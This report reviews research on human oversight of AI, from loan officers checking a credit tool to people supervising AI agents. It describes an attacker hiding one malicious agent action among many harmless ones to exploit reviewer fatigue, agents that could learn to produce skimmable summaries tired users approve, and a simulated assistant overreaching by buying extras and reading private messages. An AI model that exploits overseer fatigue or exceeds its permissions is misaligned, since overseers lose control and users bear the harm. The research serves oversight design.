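In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate how often layered safeguards would all fail in two extreme cases. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed on the same cases, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, no better than one safeguard alone. The paper is about methods for making AI systems behave as intended. Its theoretical comparison of seven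 such methods tentatively concludes that many of the ways they can fail are shared.

Two loan officers can make the same mistake for several reasons. They read the same file, which may be missing a relevant fact, and they had the same training. If both see the tool's recommendation before they form a view, it can sway them towards the same decision.

Replacing the second officer with another AI model, as COSO suggests, may not help much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of Knight and Leveson's classic software experiment, which found that programs written by separate people tended to fail on the same inputs. In the repeat, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents write 48 versions of the original program, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found many shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites research in which models' errors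 became more alike as the models became more capable, and in which a model acting as judge favoured models that resembled it. These results come from programming and model evaluation, so they don't show how often two credit models would both approve a bad loan, but they are a good reason to measure how much the models' errors overlap before counting the second model as a second layer.

Dung and Mai advise valuing safeguards that fail in different ways, even if each is less reliable on its own. Suppose the bank's second checker phones employers and reads bank statements but never sees the tool's score. If this checker catches only 30% of errors, but independently of the first officer, 140 errors remain. That is fewer than the 160 left by the apparently better officer who works from the same file.

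False overrides make independence even more important. Suppose the second officer reviews all of the first officer's decisions, including the mistakes the first officer introduced, and wrongly reverses 1% of the right ones. The number of wrong decisions falls from 296 to about 245 if the second officer catches half of them, but rises to about 334 if the second officer catches only a fifth.

### The limits of attention

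All these figures assume that the officer reads every file. If the tool makes 200 recommendations a day and each takes five minutes to check, one officer would need 16 hours and 40 minutes to check them all. In a seven-hour shift without breaks, the officer can read 84. If those 84 are chosen at random and the officer approves the rest unread, the overall catch rate falls from 50% to 21%. Even if the officer reads the 84 carefully, with a false override rate of 1%, the bank would make about 356 wrong decisions per 10,000, compared with 296 if every file were read. The officer could instead spend about two minutes on each file, but the effects on the catch rate and the false override rate are unknown.

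The bank could hire more officers or send them fewer files. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to argue that sending fewer can be safer even if it lets some errors through unchecked. Turan labelled 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying code, and chose many that were ambiguous or deliberately disguised. An automated guard scored each action for risk. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability *r* after *n* reviews was

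*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

The reviewer is 100% reliable for the first *C* reviews, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability reaches that minimum at the 65th review.

At that capacity, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through. The best policy sent the reviewer 64% of all actions and let 42% of dangerous actions through. At a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of all actions and let 22% of dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when the reviewer was sent everything.

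Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the guard sent 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

The percentages are not estimates for real reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from people, and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from it. The formula also has no term for recovery, so breaks don't help the simulated reviewer. The simulation does show that if reviewers tire at all quickly, requiring a human to check everything has a drawback that policy writers may not have considered.

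Turan limits the argument to judgements that have no clear right answer. Where the right answer eventually becomes known, as in bank fraud, Turan advises measuring both the person and the machine and using the better predictor. Loans fall in between, because the bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that governments have made human oversight a central safeguard without checking whether it works. Green examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on two controversial risk assessment tools. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

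Green first claims that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Organisations can easily avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. People with real discretion often override algorithms in harmful ways. In several US jurisdictions, for example, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants. Staff are also poorly suited to the job, since organisations often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

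The second claim is that having an overseer gives a false sense of security. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had concerns about due process and about the accuracy of COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. It still allowed judges to consider the tool as long as they used their own discretion. Green argues that discretion resolved neither concern, and that the court should have asked whether the tool belonged in sentencing at all. The court's reasoning was also circular, because a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them.

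Oversight can also move blame downwards. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had said that it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would require an agency to explain in writing, before it adopts an algorithm, why the algorithm suits the decision. The agency would also have to show that the algorithm is accurate and fair, and test whether people can oversee it. The tests would start with laboratory experiments on lay people and move on to the staff who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, in which city departments need the council's approval. At a private bank, the board or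 the regulator would have to take the council's place.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms reliably is stronger than Green's argument needs, and probably too strong. The loan officer in the example misses half of the errors and is still useful with a 1% false override rate. An overseer can help by recognising some of the tool's mistakes without overturning many of its correct outputs, even if the tool predicts better overall. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

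The claim about false security is causal and harder to establish. It implies that courts and agencies would have repaired or rejected these tools if they hadn't been able to point to human oversight. *Loomis* makes this plausible, since the court relied openly on judicial discretion. But some agencies might have adopted the same tools without any oversight. To show which happens more often, researchers would need to compare similar agencies with and without an oversight rule.

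When there is no evidence on how a person and an algorithm perform together, Green would usually leave the decision to people alone. This default also needs defending. Green accepts that algorithms can make more accurate and consistent predictions than public servants, so leaving them out could lead to more errors. The default makes more sense where the decision needs individual judgement or where a mistake would violate someone's rights. For a routine small loan, it would be fairer to test the loan officer alone, the tool alone and the two together.

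Even so, it seems right to place the burden of proof on the organisation in one important case. If a bank says that a tool would be unacceptable without a human reviewer, its whole argument for using the tool depends on that reviewer, so it should have to show that the review works.

### Designing for fallible overseers

Sterz and colleagues take Green's criticism seriously but read the research as mixed. They point to cases where operators identified a system's errors, and to designs that made people better at it. In one design, the system offers a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a guaranteed minimum rate. A person chooses from the set unless it contains only one answer, in which case that answer is final. On some tasks, this restriction made the combined decisions more accurate.

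The four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues (causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions) are most useful for finding out why an overseer fails. A bank could improve a loan officer's epistemic access with a better screen and gain nothing if managers punish overrides. Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors in the technology, the person and the workplace that help or hinder oversight. Some can do either. Officers who have to justify their decisions may pay more attention, but if they have to write a report only when they override the tool, they may find it easier to agree. An officer with a lending target has a conflict of interest when the tool recommends a doubtful loan.

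However, the four conditions don't predict what share of errors an officer will catch. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" power and knowledge, and deliberately let the threshold depend on context. An officer could appear to meet all four conditions and still introduce more errors than they fix, so a bank that uses the conditions as a checklist would also need to measure results.

Johann Laux, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, assumes that overseers will sometimes lack competence or have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions around distrust of them. The idea comes from democratic theory, in which elections, courts and the separation of powers exist partly because nobody should have to trust officials blindly. Under Laux's six principles, organisations should justify their oversight with evidence, rotate auditors, have groups make some decisions, limit any one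 institution's powers, allow people to challenge decisions, and make the oversight itself transparent.

The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for a client to win them over, but it also removes people who have learned how a system fails. Groups can improve decisions, but their members can also amplify each other's mistakes. Laux notes that two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling judgements, and would add a third.

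In the loan example, a third person could matter. Suppose that three officers each catch 50% of errors and wrongly override 5% of correct recommendations. They judge every recommendation separately, and the bank overturns it only if at least two of them object. If their mistakes are independent, the panel still catches half of the errors but wrongly overrides only about 0.7% of correct recommendations. The bank ends up with about 270 wrong decisions, compared with 680 for one such officer. However, the panel costs three times as much and loses much of its advantage if all three officers tend to misjudge the same applicants.

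In a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Laux says that people tend to trust a system more when told there is a human in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. Laux adds that a company can give an overseer two sheets of instructions and tick a box, but will know whether the instructions work only if it tests the overseer afterwards. Laux would prefer to test every policy, but concedes that this is slow and expensive. A bank could reasonably start by testing the reviews on which its most consequential decisions depend.

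### Overseers of AI agents

A person overseeing an AI agent has to follow a long series of actions instead of judging one output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this work also wears down the people who do it.

An agent can produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it may keep asking for permission, so people start to approve its requests out of habit. They also get less practice at the work the agent does for them, and gradually lose the skills needed to notice a bad step. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983, where operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as it does more of the work.

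Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could lead agents to write more of them, and later reviewers would have even less information for judging the agent's work.

Bainbridge's problem is well known, and the paper cites many studies of over-reliance and fatigue. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. It relies more on programmers' accounts of their own experience and on research into people who use AI, including an early study of brain activity in essay writers, who weren't overseeing an agent. A direct test would measure the same overseers' catch rates when they start the job and again a year later. For the loan officer with a 1% false override rate, the review would stop being useful if the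 catch rate fell from 50% to 24%.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often without time to follow the whole plan. They agree that better tools are necessary, but doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because a tired person may not read an explanation and the explanation may be wrong. They also reply that nobody has yet demonstrated that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.

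Their remedies include having people record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and making users practise the task without AI. They also recommend breaks, rotation and planted errors, which don't depend on overseers noticing their own fatigue. They admit that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that slow them down. Some remedies also take time that overseers lack. If recording a first opinion adds two minutes to each loan file, the officer's daily capacity falls from 84 files to 60.

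### The governance inversion hypothesis

Adding layers could weaken whole organisations as well as individual overseers. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes that regulatory pressure can increase governance formalisation (visible structures such as committees and policies) while reducing governance control (the actual ability to change or stop an AI system).

Frimpong suggests four ways this could happen. Authority may be spread across compliance, legal, risk and technology departments until nobody clearly owns a decision. Organisations may set up committees that look responsible but can't veto anything. Control may pass to outside vendors while the organisation remains accountable. People may delay action because they fear liability or don't know who is allowed to act.

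Suppose the loan officer notices a serious fault, but four departments must agree before anyone can switch off the tool. If they take a day each, one after another, the tool makes another 800 recommendations in the meantime. Each department may have been added for a good reason and may do its job well.

Frimpong argues that structures companies create only on paper can make practice worse, which goes further than the familiar complaint that they have no effect. But Frimpong's paper is conceptual and doesn't test this hypothesis. Frimpong calls its six propositions exploratory and expects the effect mainly where AI is complex, vendors are important and internal authority is already weak.

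The argument that regulation can weaken control would be difficult to test. Banks with riskier AI probably attract more regulation and also have more trouble controlling their systems, so regulation and weak control could be correlated even if regulation causes no harm. Banks also depend on vendors for reasons other than regulation, since buying a model is often easier than building one. Regulation can also strengthen control. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it possible to stop, and requires the bank using it to give its overseers authority. A convincing test would compare similar organisations before and after a new rule takes effect and measure how long each takes to halt a faulty system.

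Frimpong's advice to concentrate veto power seems sensible even if the hypothesis is wrong. The bank can follow it and still separate duties, as COSO advises, although the two may appear to conflict. One officer could have the power to stop the tool, while restarting it or loosening its settings would need several people's approval.

### Responsibility and appeal

Error counts leave out part of what people want from human oversight. A rejected applicant may want a reviewer who can explain the decision, consider circumstances the form had no space for, and answer for the result. Such a reviewer can matter even if they change few decisions.

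Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so putting a person's name on a decision isn't enough. An officer with 200 files a day and no practical way to refuse a recommendation doesn't meet these conditions. Responsibility can also be shared, so the managers who set the workload may be responsible too. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for frontline workers in the officer's position, who absorb the blame and protect the technology as a car's crumple zone protects its passengers.

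Reviewing appeals may be a better use of the officer's time than checking everything. Suppose 300 rejected applicants appeal and the tool was wrong about 60 of them. The error rate among appeals is then 20%, five times the rate among all recommendations. Even the officer who overturns 5% of right decisions would now fix more errors (30) than they introduce (12). At five minutes a file, reviewing the appeals would take 25 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000 files.

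Green objects that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many don't know they can appeal or lack the means to, and a correction may come too late. Appeals also do nothing about loans the bank should have refused, because those borrowers have no reason to complain. Even if the bank told every rejected applicant how to appeal, it would still need to look for mistakes in decisions that nobody appeals.

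## Experiments on people checking AI outputs

Experiments can measure how many errors people catch when they check AI outputs, because the experimenter decides what each person sees and knows which outputs are wrong. A bank's written procedure cannot show how many errors its loan officers catch. Experiments can also test whether people correct an AI's bias. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this in the experiment closest to the bank's situation.

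### Lending and hiring with a biased AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. These professionals chose between real applicants from a group of 528 members of the public. In February 2023, the members of this group had each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job. Each had also received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and chosen how much to repay.

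The researchers trained models to predict both results. The discriminatory AI, which they call "generic", used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair AI left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 460 of the professionals made their choices without AI, 474 saw grades from the fair AI and 477 saw grades from the discriminatory one. Each made twelve choices between two applicants. The researchers told those with an AI whether it took gender and nationality into account, and warned those with the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Everyone's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Lenders earned €4.40 on average and recruiters €6.00.

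The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), compares the results with what the professionals would have achieved by always following the AI.

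| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the borrowers that lenders chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the borrowers the AI recommended | n/a | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved by the people that recruiters hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the people the AI recommended | n/a | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The professionals did no better than random choice, and the AI didn't help them. They would have earned more by following it, though probably not by as much as these figures suggest, because the researchers tested the models on the same 528 applicants they used for training. The discriminatory AI was also the more profitable one to follow, so people had no financial reason to resist it.

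Without AI, the professionals slightly preferred women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI it became a preference for men, mainly because male professionals changed their choices. The discriminatory AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not remove German professionals' existing preference for German applicants.

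How could an AI that people barely followed reverse a bias? The original bias was small, so a small push was enough.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, and not automation bias. The 55% fits that conclusion. It also makes the comparison between the two AIs less informative than it sounds, because people who follow advice only slightly more often than chance have little room to follow one AI less than the other. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a short summary of the study, says that overseers are just as likely to follow either AI but leaves out the 55%, so a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that people approved whatever they saw.

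The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. Several said they would put their employer's instructions above their own doubts about fairness. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. If this is typical, a loan officer who notices that the tool disfavours some group may still do nothing unless the bank's policy makes fairness part of the job.

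Participants with the discriminatory AI rated it as no less fair than the others rated the fair AI, although the researchers had told them how it worked. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than other participants.

The design has several limits as a test of oversight. Participants picked one of two applicants instead of approving or overturning a decision, and they never learned how their choices turned out. They saw six characteristics and no CV, and some said in the workshops that they needed more context and better explanations of the grades. The experiment also cannot show how often participants caught wrong recommendations, because it measured which way their choices leaned on average and did not label individual recommendations as right or wrong.

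### Telling automation bias from algorithm aversion

Suppose a loan officer agrees with an AI tool in 95% of cases. The officer may be accepting its advice unread, or checking every file and finding that the tool is usually right. To tell which, an experimenter needs a record of what the officer would have decided without the tool, and some cases where the tool's advice is known to be wrong.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of automation bias. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice, as when a loan officer grants a bad loan on the tool's recommendation. Errors of omission are easy to overlook. In these, people miss a problem that the system did not flag, as when an officer overlooks a forged payslip because the tool raised no alert.

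Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries sixteen multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could revise their own. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight language model. According to the published counts, the 736 decisions break down as follows.

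| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where only CORA was right, and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where only the physician was right. Pure automation bias would push the first figure towards 100% and the second towards zero, while pure algorithm aversion would do the reverse. These physicians made both mistakes, sometimes rejecting correct advice and sometimes abandoning their own correct answers.

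The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. Viewed as overseers of CORA, the physicians corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers, a catch rate of 34%. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, a false override rate of about 10%. In total they gave 128 wrong answers, 36 more than CORA alone.

Most of the damage came from physicians rejecting good advice. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 61 times, and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one only 17 times. Those 17 cases may still matter more in a clinic, because wrong advice that leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. Better models would also leave physicians fewer errors to catch. With GPT-5, CORA answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly.

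Outside the laboratory, it is often impossible to tell whether an AI tool's output changed a person's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it is hard to prove automation bias affected a decision if nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been. A bank can plant errors and check whether its officers catch them, but it can't establish what an officer would have thought about a real file without seeing the tool's score.

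### Human-AI combinations before current language models

Older research often found results like CORA's, where a person with AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

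Differences here are given as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). That loss was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options (−0.27). For tasks such as writing text or making images, the average was a gain (0.19), though not clearly different from zero.

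What mattered most was who was better to begin with. Where the person was more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments found both patterns with the same design:

| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
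| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a plausible guess. If it is right, staff may be poor at overseeing tools that their organisation bought because the tools outperform them.

Overseers may still be useful despite this average, because results varied enormously between experiments and the analysis measured task performance, not the severity of harm. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance between the person and the AI, and their average was positive but uncertain.

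Whether oversight works also depends on the standard the overseer is expected to meet. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards: taking over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and achieving better results with the AI than either could alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested the third. A loan officer who doesn't meet it might still be valuable when the AI tool breaks down, but experiments in which the AI works normally throughout can't show that.

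### Trials with language models

Language models can explain their outputs fluently and answer follow-up questions, which might help people check those outputs or make people less likely to doubt them. Most of the relevant trials so far involve physicians.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, found no significant difference in diagnostic reasoning between physicians who could use GPT-4 and physicians who had only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, and the physicians who could use it did not match its score.

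Later trials are more favourable to physicians working with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnosis. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone.

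The advice in these trials was mostly good, but another trial tested the effect of bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that researchers gave 44 physicians six fictitious cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT (GPT-4o), whose suggestions they were free to reject. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors inserted. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, gives the average diagnostic score as 84.9% with error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower with flawed advice. The share of correct top diagnoses was 18.3 points lower with flawed advice.

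*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports seemingly better results from a trial with pathologists. AI assistance reduced accuracy in only 0.6% of observations, and pathologists adopted wrong advice with harmful results in only 0.2%. These figures are reassuring for patients, but they are a weaker measure of how well the pathologists checked the AI, because the denominator includes the many observations in which the AI was right. The CORA experiment also looks much safer when all decisions are counted. Physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 2.3% of all decisions, but in 35% of the decisions where they could have made that mistake.

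### What might make people better at checking

Organisations have several ways to help overseers catch more AI errors, but the evidence for these methods is uneven. Most studies measure accuracy or bias without separately reporting how often overseers catch wrong outputs and how often they override correct ones.

**Training.** All 44 physicians in the flawed-advice trial had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course, so the trial shows that trained people can remain vulnerable to automation bias. It doesn't prove that training cannot overcome the bias, as Patel claims, because it had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. General lessons about AI may also work less well than practice on the particular mistakes a system makes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, and notes that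 their early experiences with it strongly shape what they do later. That would be a reason for the bank to show officers some of the tool's known failures in their first week.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which bias fell by 13% when participants first did a much shorter exercise, an implicit association test designed to reveal unconscious preferences. The test costs little, but most of the bias remained.

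**Accountability for the result.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect the strength of automation bias. The Joint Research Centre experiment paid all participants by results, and they still chose no better than chance. Because there was no group paid differently, the experiment can't show what accountability added. It does illustrate a possible drawback, because pay depended only on performance and the discriminatory AI predicted performance best. A loan officer whose bonus depends only on repayments has a similar incentive to accept a tool that treats some applicants unfairly. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, and may feel that whoever told them to use it is responsible.

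**More time and less effort.** In a randomised experiment described in the same safety report, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when each correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. The experiment varied effort, not the time allowed, so it supports longer reviews only indirectly. In the Goh trial on patient care decisions, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions and took longer, so the extra time, GPT-4 or both may have helped.

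If the bank allowed six minutes per file instead of five, an officer's daily capacity would fall from 84 files to 70. It would probably be cheaper to start by making an override take no more writing than an approval.

**Explanations.** The evidence that explanations help is weak, although providers often offer them as the solution. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

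The CORA experiment suggests one reason, which is that a source that looks relevant can make a wrong answer more credible. When physicians thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, they resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. They also adopted correct advice more often, in 77% of the cases where they had been wrong, compared with 34%. The comparison for wrong advice rests on few cases. Chanda and colleagues also relied on the physicians' own judgements of support instead of assigning it at random, so some physicians may have found a citation convincing because the answer had already persuaded them.

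*Trusting the Tool* reports earlier research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A loan tool that highlights the payslip line where it found the applicant's income would meet this condition, since the officer can look at the line, but one that displays "income: negative factor" probably would not. Good explanations like the payslip highlight take work to develop, and the officer needs time to read them.

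**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer.** *Trusting the Tool* also cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to commit to an answer first. Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Physicians in both arrangements did better than those using conventional resources, but neither arrangement clearly outperformed the AI alone.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't always stop people from abandoning a correct decision. Every physician in the CORA experiment decided first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. They also kept 61 wrong answers when CORA was right, so committing to an answer may make people more stubborn in general. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so their experiment can't show whether it does. Deciding first also means that the officer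 has to do the whole assessment before getting any help from the tool. For easy files, that may remove most of the reason for buying it.

**Planted errors.** The EDPS checklist recommends planting errors in an overseer's queue. The flawed-advice trial used this technique to measure how physicians responded to mistakes, and it clearly works for that purpose. To find out whether it also keeps people alert, an experimenter would need to compare overseers who expect planted errors with overseers who don't, and test both groups on errors that nobody planted.

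Measuring an improvement takes more planted errors than managers might expect. Suppose the bank thinks a new screen will raise its officers' catch rate from 40% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 390 planted errors before the change and 390 after it. At five minutes per file, officers would spend 65 hours checking fake files. The bank could spread this work over a year and many officers, but it would struggle to test six measures one after another.

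### What the laboratory leaves out

Errors are much more common in experiments than in most working systems because researchers need enough of them to study. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of cases, which gave Chanda and colleagues 92 wrong answers. With an error rate of 2%, the same experiment would have produced about fifteen, and most physicians would have seen none. But people may behave differently when a system is almost always right. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which reports a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors. If so, people would probably catch a smaller share of errors when using an accurate loan tool than they do in experiments.

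Experiments are also short. The Joint Research Centre's participants made twelve choices, the dermatologists answered sixteen questions, and the physicians with flawed advice worked on six cases. A loan officer with 84 files a day exceeds each of these totals in a morning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research in which people under mental strain were especially likely to skip their own checks, so a full shift should lower the catch rate further.

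Experts may be less prone to automation bias when the task matches their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that matched their work, and the survey found much weaker evidence of it in other studies that did the same. Research with online workers may therefore exaggerate how readily professionals accept bad advice.

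Professionals may instead reject too much good advice. Medical Economics reports that roughly three quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The dermatologists and the bankers fit this description. Training bank officers only to distrust the tool could make them worse overseers, because they would catch a few more errors but overturn many more correct recommendations.

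No applicant lost a home or a job because of a choice in these experiments, and no participant risked dismissal for overriding the AI. Real consequences could make overseers more careful, but they could also make them more obedient, as the interviews about company interest suggest. Researchers have trouble testing this. Aylin Caliskan, senior author of the University of Washington study, said that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns.

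Experimenters also tend to use questions with one right answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. For example, a loan officer might receive a summary in which the income is right, the employment history is incomplete and the conclusion is debatable. If the officer corrects one sentence but still approves a bad loan, it is not obvious whether an experimenter should count the check as successful.

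## Experiments on written rules, roles and frameworks

Researchers have tested written rules, assigned roles and frameworks much less often than human checks of AI outputs. Most experiments on rules, roles and frameworks measure choices in a simulation or answers to a questionnaire.

### Permission rules for an AI agent

An organisation whose AI agent can send messages or spend money can have a person approve each action, or it can set rules in advance. Rules might protect better, because people can think about them before requests arrive. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 US adults who did not work in software.

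Each participant supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions an AI model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

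| | Approve every action | AI model flags actions | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than AI flagging, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

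Under the rules, the agent carried out 148 of its 245 excessive actions. Participants approved 133 of these at the prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision until the prompt appeared.

For three of the four categories, "ask" was a sensible choice. A ban on spending would have blocked the excessive lounge pass but also the necessary ride to the airport. Participants wrote six "never" rules in these categories, and the rules blocked eleven excessive actions and eleven necessary ones in total.

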